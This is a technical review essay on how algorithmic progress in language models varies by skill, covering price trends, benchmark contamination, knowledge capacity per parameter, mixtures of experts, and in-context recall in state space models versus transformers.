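Companies publish their prices but often keep training compute secret, so more data is available on prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what each model cost to run on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token at the time. They then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025, counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Besides GPQA Diamond and Mock AIME, they used SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes bugs in real software.

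| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, all models | 90% interval | Data points | Yearly fall, open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 53 | 4.6x |
| Mock AIME | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 42 | 4.7x |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32.2x | 13 | too few models |

The price of mathematics seems to have fallen about twice as fast as the price of science questions, but the intervals overlap. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a 90% interval of roughly 0.7 to 7 for the ratio between them, so there may be no difference. The difference disappears among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition keeps the price of these models close to the cost of the computation, so they are the better guide to technical progress. However, the price of mathematics also fell about twice as fast when Gundlach and colleagues included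 models that were not the cheapest for their score, which favours a real difference. For software engineering, the data can't rule out a rise in price.

The contrast is far greater within a single benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the lowest range of scores fell by 1.7x a year, and the price of reaching the highest range fell by 31x. Earlier work at Epoch AI by Ben Cottier and others also found that prices fell faster at higher performance, with token prices falling by 10x to 1,000x a year. Gundlach and colleagues think that developers of stronger models may have made more use of distillation and mixtures of experts. Another cause is probably that the first model to reach a record score is often very expensive, which makes almost any successor look cheap by comparison.

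A comparison of gains between skills has to hold difficulty constant. If one researcher measures mathematics near the limit of what models can do and another measures reading comprehension at a level models passed years ago, the two rates of gain may differ tenfold because of difficulty alone.

Prices also don't measure training compute, because they reflect the cost of running a model, the hardware and the seller's margin. Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to reduce the effect of margins and divided out the falling cost of hardware. They attribute about 3x a year to better algorithms, with nearly identical figures for science questions (3.2x) and mathematics (3.3x).

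### Leaked questions, targeted training and flat curves

Adding questions to a test reduces sampling error but does not remove other distortions, such as contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in the training data. *LeakScale* (2026) compares models trained on material that exposed them to the test tasks with otherwise matched models that had no such exposure. Exposure raised accuracy in every combination of model and subject, even after the experimenters reformulated the tasks. With one kind of reformulation, the increase ranged from 3.2 to 10.3 percentage points.

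On a benchmark where tenfold compute is worth 15 points, those increases would look like effective-compute gains of about 1.6x and 4.9x, even with no improvement in method. Accidental leaks may have weaker effects than deliberate exposure, but uneven contamination could still produce a threefold difference between two benchmarks. Because the effect varied by model and subject, subtracting a standard correction would not remove it.

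Targeted training is harder to classify. Developers increasingly select or generate data for the tasks they want their models to do well on, often mathematics and programming. A model trained this way may really be better at competition mathematics. But it is a mistake to credit the whole gain to reasoning training when some of it came from the mathematical data, and then to expect the same gain in a subject for which no one has collected such data.

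When baseline scores rise slowly with compute, as they do near a benchmark's ceiling, an ordinary improvement can translate into an enormous compute multiple. In an extreme case, straight-line fits by Davidson and colleagues put the gain from Minerva combined with a majority vote over many answers at 1.2 million times on MATH and 6 times on GSM8K, although both are mathematics benchmarks. Plain PaLM models probably improved so slowly on MATH that almost any successful technique would have produced a huge multiple.

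Contamination and noise can't plausibly account for all the differences. Two- to fivefold distortions are too small to explain why one technique is worth more than 20x on factual questions but nothing on translation, or more than 43x on one collection of text but almost nothing on another. They could explain the fourfold difference between Mock AIME and GPQA Diamond, and the twofold difference in how fast the two became cheaper.

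### What a controlled experiment would need

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues called for experiments that compare the same family of models with and without an enhancement, train them compute-optimally, and choose the benchmarks in advance. Two experiments from 2026 show how much care that comparison takes, although both calculate their compute multiples from how well models predict text, not separately for each skill.

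Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, compared several transformer designs, including one that adds layers partway through training. They tuned each design separately; with the standard transformer's settings, one of the simpler modifications would have lost more than a third of its advantage. To reach the same loss, the standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute as the growing model at $10^{20}$ FLOP, and about 1.8 times as much at $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP.

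The same growing model matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on CORE, a combined score over many benchmarks, with roughly 20 times less compute. Its gain over the standard transformer in the experiment was only 1.8x. Most of the difference presumably comes from other improvements since 2020, such as better training data, which the standard transformer shared. A study that used a 2020 baseline for mathematics and a 2026 baseline for coding would make the gains in the two skills look hugely different even if they were the same.

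*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much more compute a diffusion language model needs than an ordinary one to reach the same loss. Diffusion models fill in masked words, and can fill in several at once, instead of writing from left to right. The researchers trained about 1,700 models. For each design, they trained 7 to 10 model sizes at each of five compute budgets, took the best loss at each budget and fitted a curve. They then looked up the diffusion model's loss on the ordinary model's curve, at a point covered by actual runs to avoid extrapolation.

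Even so, the result depended on the scoring. The conventional score for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its loss, averaged over random word orders that the model never uses in practice. By that score, the diffusion model needed 17.8 times the compute of an ordinary model. When Wang and colleagues scored the same trained models by their exact loss in the order they generate text, the multiple fell to 12.8. For another design, it fell from 16.5 to 9.6. The change in scoring alone lowered the multiple by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7.

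To compare gains across skills, an experimenter would have to fit such a curve for every benchmark, with baseline runs large enough to exceed the new method's score on each. The benchmarks should include some that the method is not expected to improve. The baseline models and the models using the new method would need the same training data, free of test questions, and the same number of tokens per answer, unless longer answers are the method being tested.

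Measuring these differences would also take several training runs per setting, with real random variation between them. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), three runs of one reinforcement-learning method scored 57.5%, 57.9% and 58.6%. Three runs of another method, DPO, all scored 51.18% because the software had failed to pass the random seed to the part that orders the training data. The experimenters had in effect trained the same model three times.

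Finally, the benchmarks would need many questions. If tenfold compute raises scores by 15 points, distinguishing a 3x gain on one skill from a 10x gain on another by two standard errors takes about 600 questions per benchmark, even when the baseline curves are known exactly. Distinguishing 8x from 12x takes more than 5,000.

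## Why some techniques help reasoning more than factual knowledge

A model can apply a procedure it has learned to any number of problems, but each fact it stores takes up room in its weights. It can work out 347 + 586 with rules it has used on other sums, but it can't work out the year a particular bridge opened. The weights have to contain that year unless it is in the prompt or the model can look it up. A technique that teaches better procedures may therefore do almost nothing to improve a model's answers to trivia questions.

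### How many facts fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained models of many sizes on short biographies. Because the details were random, a model could not infer one from another, so the researchers could calculate how many bits of information it had stored. Models trained on each fact about 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

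When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the architecture hardly mattered. Several transformer designs stored close to 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even after Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward layers, which hold a large share of a transformer's parameters.

Each invented biography contains about 48 bits, so a model with a billion parameters, which can store 2 billion bits, could hold about 40 million biographies. A model with a trillion parameters can store 2 trillion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store more than the contents of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

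An ordinary training run falls far short of this limit. A biography is roughly 70 tokens long, so showing 40 million of them 1,000 times takes nearly 3 trillion tokens. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a billion-parameter model trains on only 20 billion. Factual recall could therefore still improve at the same model size, but the limit prevents a small model from storing everything a much larger one can.

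A model can learn a procedure without storing every case. There are 100 million ways to add two whole numbers below 10,000, but 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying cover them all. Well-chosen examples can teach a small model to solve problems it has never seen, whereas learning when one bridge opened doesn't help it work out when another did.

Reasoning and factual knowledge overlap somewhat. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, points out that a model can narrow a founding year down to about 500 plausible years, so it has to store only about 9 bits. Mathematical reasoning also depends on remembered theorems.

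### Different model sizes for knowledge and code

If facts need parameters and procedures mostly need examples, the best way to use a fixed amount of training compute should differ between them. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested this for factual questions and programming, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning. They define a skill by the datasets that measure it, and several datasets can represent one skill. A dataset qualifies if scores on it correlate with the ability to do the intended thing. They formed their hypotheses on nine datasets and checked them on ten others.

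Roberts and colleagues chose nine compute budgets between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. At a fixed budget, a larger model trains on less text. At $6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, for example, a model with 100 million parameters can train on 10 billion tokens, but one with 400 million can train on only 2.5 billion. For each budget and dataset, they plotted the loss on the correct answers against model size and fitted a parabola. The parabola's lowest point gives the best model size for that budget and dataset.

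The best model for factual questions was larger, and trained on less text, than the one that minimises loss on general text, while the best model for programming was smaller and trained on more. This pattern held across the datasets. The training data could have caused it, since 58% was knowledge-rich documents and only 20% was code, so the researchers also varied the proportions. Increasing the share of code raised the best model size for programming, and increasing the share of knowledge-rich text raised it for factual questions. But at equal shares, factual questions still needed the larger model. The researchers ran this check only at the smallest compute budget.

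The compute-equivalent gain assumes a compute-optimal baseline, but these results mean that no single series of training runs is optimal for both programming and factual questions. If the baseline models are the best size for general text, a developer can show a gain at programming without any new technique, by training a smaller model for longer. The same change would register as a loss on factual questions.

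The error is small near the optimal model size. The best size for validation texts that tracked knowledge differed from the best size for those that tracked code by just over 30% in the smallest experiments and by more than 10% at the three largest budgets. Under the Chinchilla law's published exponents (0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens), a model 50% too large for its budget wastes only about 5% of its compute, while a model a tenth of the optimal size wastes about four-fifths. The choice of baseline should therefore matter much more, and differently for each skill, when developers make a model very small so that it is cheap to run.

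### Adding experts

Some techniques help factual knowledge more than reasoning. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Adding experts therefore gives the model more parameters in which to store knowledge, but barely changes the number of parameters active for each token or the compute per token.

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared mixture-of-experts models with dense ones, in which every parameter is active for every token. One task was to memorise a phone book of random names and numbers. The largest phone book a model could recall with 90% accuracy depended on its total number of parameters, however few were active. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many, using about a tenth of the compute per token.

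The other task was to find the shortest path between two points in a 50-point network. Adding experts gave no consistent benefit, and accuracy depended on the number of active parameters. Jelassi and colleagues also proved that, for a simpler path problem, a one-layer transformer below a certain width fails however many experts it has, while a somewhat wider dense model can solve it. They then trained models of up to about 2.1 billion parameters on ordinary text or mathematics. Mixture-of-experts models roughly matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on factual questions, but scored lower on commonsense and mathematics tests.

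Other measurements also suggest that the factual knowledge of a mixture-of-experts model depends more on its total parameters than on the parameters active at a time. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, though it used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time. Across 41 released mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual accuracy, while active parameters explained 41%.

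More experts can even make a model worse at mathematics. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, training loss kept falling and accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, kept rising. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose until the models had about 6 billion parameters in total, or around 20 training tokens per parameter, and then fell.

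Nakamura and colleagues suggest that when a model has too many experts, each one is trained on too little text. The model might then memorise well but fail to learn procedures that generalise. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems and a majority vote over 128 answers both raised scores overall, but neither removed the decline. With more training text, the best number of experts for mathematics might be higher.

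Going past that peak, at nearly the same compute, gives a compute-equivalent gain above 1x on TriviaQA and below 1x on GSM8K. The constant 2x that Gundlach and colleagues assign to mixtures of experts cannot describe both. However, it isn't always obvious which skill a test measures. Jelassi and colleagues classify HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage, as commonsense reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues classify it as memorisation.

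### Changing the mix of training data

Training tokens used for code can't be used for history or medicine. When Roberts and colleagues raised the share of code in their training data from about 11% to more than 80%, results on programming tests improved more than when they kept the original mix and moved up to the next compute budget. Each budget is on average slightly more than twice the previous one, so for programming, the change was probably equivalent to multiplying compute by about two or more.

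As the ratio of code to knowledge-rich text rose, loss fell on The Stack, a collection of code, but rose steadily on two collections of web pages. The gain on web text was therefore below 1x. The architecture and training algorithm stayed the same, and whether the change counted as a gain or a loss depended on the test text.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how junk text affects the amount of useful knowledge a model stores. They mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk, to imitate the large share of internet text that contains little worth remembering. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the junk reduced the useful knowledge stored by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures, the reduction was only a factor of 1.3.

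Adding a special token to every useful passage cut the 20-fold loss in stored knowledge to twofold. This is similar to putting "wikipedia.org" at the top of each Wikipedia article. A model of the same size then stored ten times as much knowledge, so better methods can help factual recall when a model is far from its storage limit. The experiment used synthetic data, and the benefit on real web text may be smaller.

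### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation should help a small model learn procedures more than facts. A large model's worked solutions show steps that the small model can reuse. But a 7-billion-parameter student can store at most 0.7% of what a trillion-parameter teacher could, whatever text it is trained on.

Synthetic text can raise the number of times a model sees a rare fact. In the measurements above, going from 100 to 1,000 exposures doubles what a model stores per parameter, but takes ten times as many training tokens for those facts. The benefit can be greater if the rest of the data is mostly junk. For procedures, a developer can generate almost unlimited new problems with solutions, and each can strengthen the same few skills.

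DistilBERT is a weak test of this argument because it had only 40% fewer parameters than its teacher. Epoch AI mentions Microsoft's Phi models as an example of how much synthetic data can improve efficiency, but doesn't give separate figures for reasoning and knowledge.

Steven Byrnes gives data a larger role in his post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), though he says he is "not remotely an expert". His example is nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on the CORE benchmark for about \$73 of computing, compared with about \$43,000 in 2019. He guesses that 8x of this roughly 600-fold saving comes from better training text, 5x from better learning algorithms and the rest from hardware and engineering. Nanochat learned from selected educational pages, whereas GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to. CORE scores knowledge and reasoning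 together, so the 8x could combine very different gains in each.

Byrnes also thinks distillation is the main reason for the roughly threefold yearly fall in running costs that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms. They measured that fall on science and mathematics questions, so if Byrnes is right, the cost of answering obscure factual questions has probably fallen more slowly.

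### Whether recent small models know more

Li tested this with 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity, such as the founding years of museums and the specialities of little-known computer scientists. He left out questions that a model could answer by reasoning. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. On questions at the third level of obscurity, models below a billion parameters scored near zero and the largest reached 97%.

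He then asked whether newer models did better than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). Earlier research had suggested that the size needed for a given capability halves every 3.5 months, which would have meant a rise of 1.29 points a month.

Li concludes that factual capacity doesn't compress. A flat trend is the simplest reading, but his interval is also consistent with a modest improvement. Dividing the yearly change by the effect of size gives an improvement equivalent to multiplying the parameter count by about 1.3 each year, with a range of 0.9 to 1.8. The rate he rejects corresponds to a factor of nearly 11.

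He repeated the calculation with scores that developers had published for four standard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Main content | Models | Points gained per month at constant size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 30 | 1.99 |

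At these rates, a model of constant size gains about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond and less than half a point on SimpleQA. Small models have become far better at difficult science questions without a comparable improvement in factual recall. The trend combines the effects of distillation, better data and training on reasoning tasks, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The SimpleQA result covers only ten models. Li's own test covers many more, but he dropped questions that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong, which probably makes accuracy appear more closely tied to size than it is. The two tests have different weaknesses, and both show slow progress on facts.

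In 30 comparisons of the same model with and without a thinking mode, longer thinking raised factual accuracy by an average of only 2.3 points, equivalent to about 1.4 times more parameters. The effect ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. The gain was largest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared for the most obscure, as one would expect if thinking helps a model retrieve facts it has stored but cannot add new ones.

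Scores can fall without any loss of knowledge. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 47% of the questions correctly, compared with 54% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Li links such drops to newer models' greater tendency to decline to answer, which he scores as zero.

### Looking facts up instead

A small model with a search engine doesn't need to store every fact, so search is a good way around the storage limit for many practical questions. Toolformer's gain of more than 20x on factual questions came from tools of this kind. Li cites earlier work by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval succeeded on little-known facts where stored knowledge failed.

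Retrieval moves some of the computation from training to inference. A model uses roughly two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. A 10-billion-parameter model that reads 10,000 tokens of search results uses about $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations, as many as a dense trillion-parameter model uses to write a 100-token answer from memory. If the larger model is a mixture of experts with a twentieth of its parameters active, its answer takes a twentieth as many operations. Effective compute normally excludes all of this inference computation.

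Search also helps only if the model uses it. On questions about founding and opening years, Li found wrong-answer rates of 37% to 47% in some groups, because models often gave a plausible year instead of declining to answer. A model that is confidently wrong may never start a search. In open-ended work, a model may also lack the knowledge to search for the right thing, such as a drug interaction it has never encountered.

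Comparisons between models must specify whether both can search. If only the new model can, its score on factual questions reflects the search engine as well as its training. If both can, a small model may come close to a large one on SimpleQA even though it has stored far fewer facts. Li excluded scores obtained with search, so his yearly gain of about 1.3x applies to stored knowledge. It could greatly understate how much better small models have become at answering factual questions in everyday use.

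## Architectures with similar perplexity but different recall and copying

A language model can also use facts it hasn't stored if they are in its input. If someone pastes a contract into the prompt and asks for the delivery date, the model has to find the date in the text. This skill, called in-context recall, depends heavily on the architecture. Two models can predict ordinary text almost equally well even though one is far worse at recall, and a compute-equivalent gain calculated from perplexity will barely reflect the difference.

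### Keeping the past or compressing it

A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token in its input. For each token, an attention layer computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the content. To help predict the next token, the layer computes a query, compares it with all the keys and averages the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match the query best. Both the record and the computation per new token grow with the length of the input.

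Fixed-state models avoid that growth by compressing everything they have read into a memory of constant size, the state. They include Mamba (a state space model), RWKV (a modern recurrent network) and several kinds of linear attention. The simplest linear attention layer multiplies each key by its value and adds the product to a running total:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

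Here $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ are the key, value and query for token $t$, $S_t$ is the state after that token, and $o_t$ is the layer's output.

Researchers often test in-context recall with a task called associative recall. The input lists key-value pairs, such as "B 7, F 2, K 9", and then repeats one of the keys. If the repeated key is F, the correct answer is 2.

Suppose a linear attention layer represents B by the vector (1, 0) and F by (0, 1). After the first two pairs, the state is 7 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (7, 2), and multiplying it by the vector for F gives 2. Now add K, with the vector (0.6, 0.8) and the value 9. The state becomes (12.4, 9.2), and the same query for F gives 9.2 instead of 2 because the vectors for K and F overlap. In two dimensions, any third vector must overlap with at least one of the first two. A standard attention layer keeps the three pairs separate and can put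 nearly all its weight on the exact match.

Newer designs reduce this interference, though the state still has a fixed size. Some let old contents fade, and some use the "delta rule", which removes what the state holds under a key before writing a new value there.

### Recall in ordinary text

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured how much recall matters for predicting real text. They trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large public text collection, mostly using 10 billion tokens per model. The models included transformers, RWKV and gated convolutions such as Hyena, which are closely related to fixed-state models. A convolution combines tokens using weights that depend on the distance between them, not their content, so it can't easily search for a match at an arbitrary distance.

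They then picked out the tokens that seemed to need recall. A token qualified if it completed a two-token sequence that had already appeared in the same text but was rare in the training data, occurring at most 1,250 times. The rarity condition excludes phrases like "of the", which a model can complete from what it learned in training. In one passage, the name of a bistro, Maison Bergey, appears again more than 700 tokens after its first mention. An attention model with about 350 million parameters completed the name correctly, but an RWKV model of the same size did not.

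Such tokens made up 6.4% of the test text. The table gives the perplexity of six of the models, all trained on 10 billion tokens:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Operations per 2,048-token input (trillions) | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 | 2.46 | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena | 158 | 2.41 | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| RWKV | 169 | 2.08 | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |
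| Attention | 360 | 6.23 | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Hyena | 358 | 5.03 | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| RWKV | 351 | 4.31 | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |

The smaller RWKV model is slightly better than the smaller attention model on ordinary tokens and much worse on recall tokens, where its loss is 0.97 nats higher (nats are the units of loss when using natural logarithms). Because recall tokens are only 6.4% of the text, this adds about 0.97 × 0.064, or 0.06 nats, to the average loss. That raises perplexity by about 6%, which one could easily mistake for the effect of slightly worse training.

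Arora and colleagues attribute 82% of the average perplexity gap between gated convolutions and attention to recall tokens. The share is about 40% for a convolution without gating and 100% for RWKV. They cap the share at 100% when a model beats attention on all other tokens.

Making the Hyena model larger helped surprisingly little with recall. A 70-million-parameter attention model had a perplexity of 2.41 on recall tokens. A Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on five times as much text, had a worse perplexity of 3.43.

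Gated convolutions had already solved associative recall perfectly in their developers' tests, but those tests had a single query per input, at a fixed position, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Ordinary text may require several recalls at unpredictable positions. When Arora and colleagues put several queries in each input and used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, two-layer attention models with a width of 64 solved the task at every length up to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions needed a width at least equal to the input length to exceed 90% accuracy.

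### Copying and the limit on a fixed state

Copying is the extreme case of recall, because the model has to reproduce its entire input. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) proves that no model with a fixed-size state can copy inputs of every length.

The proof is a counting argument. A state of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ different values. Once the model has read the input, the copy it produces depends only on the state. If two inputs lead to the same state, the model produces the same copy for both, and at least one copy is wrong. So the model can copy at most $2^b$ inputs correctly. With $D$ possible tokens, there are $D^L$ inputs of length $L$, and if all of them are equally likely,

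$$\text{error rate} \geq 1 - \frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

For example, a 10-bit state has 1,024 possible values, so a model with such a state can copy at most 5.8% of the 17,576 three-letter strings. Each additional letter requires another 4.7 bits. The limit doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a larger network or a longer training run cannot help unless the state grows too.

A two-layer transformer can copy very long random strings. It takes the last few tokens it has written, finds where they occurred in the input, and outputs the token that followed them there. This works unless the same short sequence occurs twice in the input. The network's size needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input length. This is consistent with the counting argument, because the transformer's record of the input grows with every token.

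The proof keeps the state size fixed while the input length grows without limit. It doesn't show that any task with a maximum length is impossible, because developers can enlarge the state, and usually do when they enlarge the model. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a state of only a thousand 32-bit numbers has enough bits for about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Ordinary text is also easier to store than random tokens because a model can compress it. An infinite compute-equivalent gain would therefore require a task with no maximum length, or a baseline whose state stays the same size as the rest of the model grows.

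The order of the input also matters. If a model is given the name to look up before the phone book, it can ignore all the other entries. In experiments where the name came first, fixed-state models trained on short inputs handled longer ones perfectly.

Existing models fail at recall long before they reach the limit. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba models with Pythia, a family of transformers, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families were trained on the Pile, and at each size Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity. The researchers gave each model a phone book, two solved examples and a name to look up. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, even the smallest Pythia model was more accurate than the largest Mamba. This reverses their ranking by perplexity, which could not happen if the same multiplier applied to every skill.

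On a standard reading test with questions about a paragraph, the largest Pythia and Mamba models did about equally well on short paragraphs, but Mamba's score fell faster as the paragraphs got longer. The smallest Pythia also beat the largest Mamba at copying passages of ordinary text. The larger Mamba models had enough bits in their states to hold those passages, so the memory limit cannot explain that failure.

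### Learning from examples in the input

In-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input, is a related skill that involves more than recall. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) studies it using a stream of noisy examples that all follow one hidden linear rule. The model has to predict the next output at every step, and its score is its total excess error over the stream.

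The simplest state space models do better than the simplest attention models when the model only has to update a running estimate of the rule. They give older examples exponentially less weight, which is the best possible weighting based on age alone. State space models also need less memory than attention when an output corresponds to an input from a known number of steps earlier.

When a model has to find the relevant earlier input by its content, a state space model of the kind analysed needs exponentially greater width to match attention. Experiments with Mamba-2 and LLaMA-type transformers followed the same pattern, although the proofs cover simplified versions of both architectures.

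So the compute-equivalent gain of attention over a state space model can be below 1x on one part of in-context learning and very large on another. Jelassi and colleagues also mention that LSTMs, an older design, easily learn to track a small variable through long inputs, while transformers fail at this task on inputs unlike those in their training.

### How much better training recovers

The proof shows a limit on what a fixed-state model can represent, but most of the measured failures could come from what the model learns in ordinary training. Several groups have tested this by changing the training but not the architecture.

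Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, changed only Mamba's starting weights. They set its layers to forget almost nothing at first, so each layer began as a rough approximation of linear attention. A small Mamba then learned to copy strings in a few hundred training steps, compared with tens of thousands in earlier work, and could copy strings twice as long as those it was trained on with reasonable accuracy.

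Recall also depends on the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the weights. *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) reports more than 3,000 experiments, in which Mamba and Hyena succeeded at associative recall only within a narrow range of learning rates. Outside that range their accuracy was close to zero, whereas attention worked over a wide range. Arora and colleagues tried only a few learning rates, which could miss the narrow range entirely. With careful tuning, Mamba solved the task even when the input was much longer than the model was wide. Mamba could also solve it with a single layer, whereas attention needed more than one.

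Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that the two families differ mainly in how easily they learn, and less in what they can express. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because Hyena still performed much worse than attention in narrow models after tuning, and wider models, which have larger states, recalled more.

A fixed-state model may also fail because its training examples are too hard at the start. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested whether tiny models could recall one of four pairs after a long stretch of irrelevant tokens. One model scored 2.1%, about the level of guessing. The same architecture scored 100% after training that gradually increased the distance between the pairs and the query. The gradual training succeeded in seven of ten runs, compared with one in ten without it. These results are preliminary and not peer reviewed,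 and the models had far smaller states than those in practical use. They are therefore stronger evidence that gradual training can fix the failure than of how often it would.

### A smaller gap in newer models

The most direct update of *Zoology* is *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, November 2026). Lindqvist and Orvieto trained four recent linear attention designs and a standard attention model, each with about 340 million parameters, on 15 billion tokens of educational web pages. The linear designs had 0.12 to 0.22 nats more loss than standard attention on recall tokens, defined as in *Zoology*, while the difference on all other tokens was between −0.02 and +0.04 nats.

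Recall tokens made up only 1.7% of this text, so even the largest recall deficit adds less than 0.004 nats to the average loss. Kimi Delta Attention, the best of the four designs, was worse at recall than standard attention but had a lower average loss, so it would rank first by perplexity.

The deficit was also smaller than in *Zoology*, where Hyena and RWKV were 0.65 to 0.97 nats behind, though some of the change may come from the different text and vocabulary. The deficit was still large over long distances, with the linear designs 0.52 to 0.85 nats behind when a rare token recurred at least 512 tokens later, after the same preceding token.

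Measured recall also depends on the prompt. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answers in some documents and checked whether the models would give the replacements. When the prompt was the original question, the model with standard attention did so 16.4% of the time and the one with Kimi Delta Attention 14.4%. When the prompt instead ended with the four words just before the answer in the document, the figures rose to 73.8% and 60.3%. The two models would have looked nearly equal at recall on a benchmark made only of ordinary questions.

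The researchers trained single layers directly on recall to find out whether the state was too small. A layer could retrieve roughly one pair for every 32 numbers in its state, and changing the parameter count without changing the state size made little difference. A single layer as large as one in their language models retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. The language models clearly have room to store much more than they learn to store in ordinary training.

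Copying gave a similar result. DeltaNet, one of the four designs, predicted 56% of the tokens correctly when copying a 2,048-token passage, compared with 95.4% for standard attention. After training on copying, DeltaNet reached 99.8% on 4,096-token passages. The trained attention model copied those perfectly but fell to 3% at 8,192 tokens, because its method of encoding position did not extend that far. DeltaNet still reached 62% at 16,384 tokens. A trained transformer may therefore fail to copy long inputs, even though attention can copy them in theory.

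Training on nothing but copying badly damaged DeltaNet's ability to predict new text. A milder approach was to repeat some sentences later in the training text and give extra weight to tokens that the model predicted much better with distant context. These changes were made only in the last fifth of training and kept the total amount of text the same. They raised accuracy at extracting facts from documents by an average of 18.5 percentage points across the four linear designs. They also eliminated the long-distance gap on recall tokens relative to an attention model with ordinary training.

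However, average perplexity on two other collections of text rose by 2.0, so an effective-compute figure based on perplexity would count this improvement as a decline. The comparison with ordinary attention also makes the linear designs look somewhat better than it should, because attention models benefited from the same changes.

A design change can improve recall without measurably lowering perplexity. In *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, Rochau (2026) designed state space layers that store several independent values at once. In small models, these layers beat three versions of Mamba on the hardest recall tests. In language models with about 500 million parameters, the feature that had improved recall did not lower the loss, but each design was trained only once, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

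### Adding a few attention layers

Developers can also combine Mamba and attention layers in one model. Trockman and colleagues replaced one layer of an eight-layer Mamba model with attention, and the resulting model copied strings perfectly, including strings twice as long as those in its training data.

Arora and colleagues also tested a simple gated convolution model of about 350 million parameters with and without attention layers. Without them, its perplexity on recall tokens was 5.98. With three attention layers, 6.3% of the total, this fell to 1.95, slightly better than the full attention model's 1.98. The hybrid also had a lower overall perplexity than the full attention model, 8.59 compared with 9.44, and used 18% fewer operations.

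In another version, the three layers applied attention only to tokens that had already appeared in the input. This closed 85% of the gap in loss on recall tokens. Applying attention to randomly chosen tokens gave no improvement over the plain convolution at this size. The contrast is good evidence that the missing ability was recall and that the extra layers did not help simply by adding computation.

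Larger studies have found similar results. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) cites a comparison by Waleffe and colleagues in which a small fraction of attention layers closed much of the gap on recall-heavy tasks. According to *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026), hybrids with relatively few attention layers often match or outperform models that use only attention layers.

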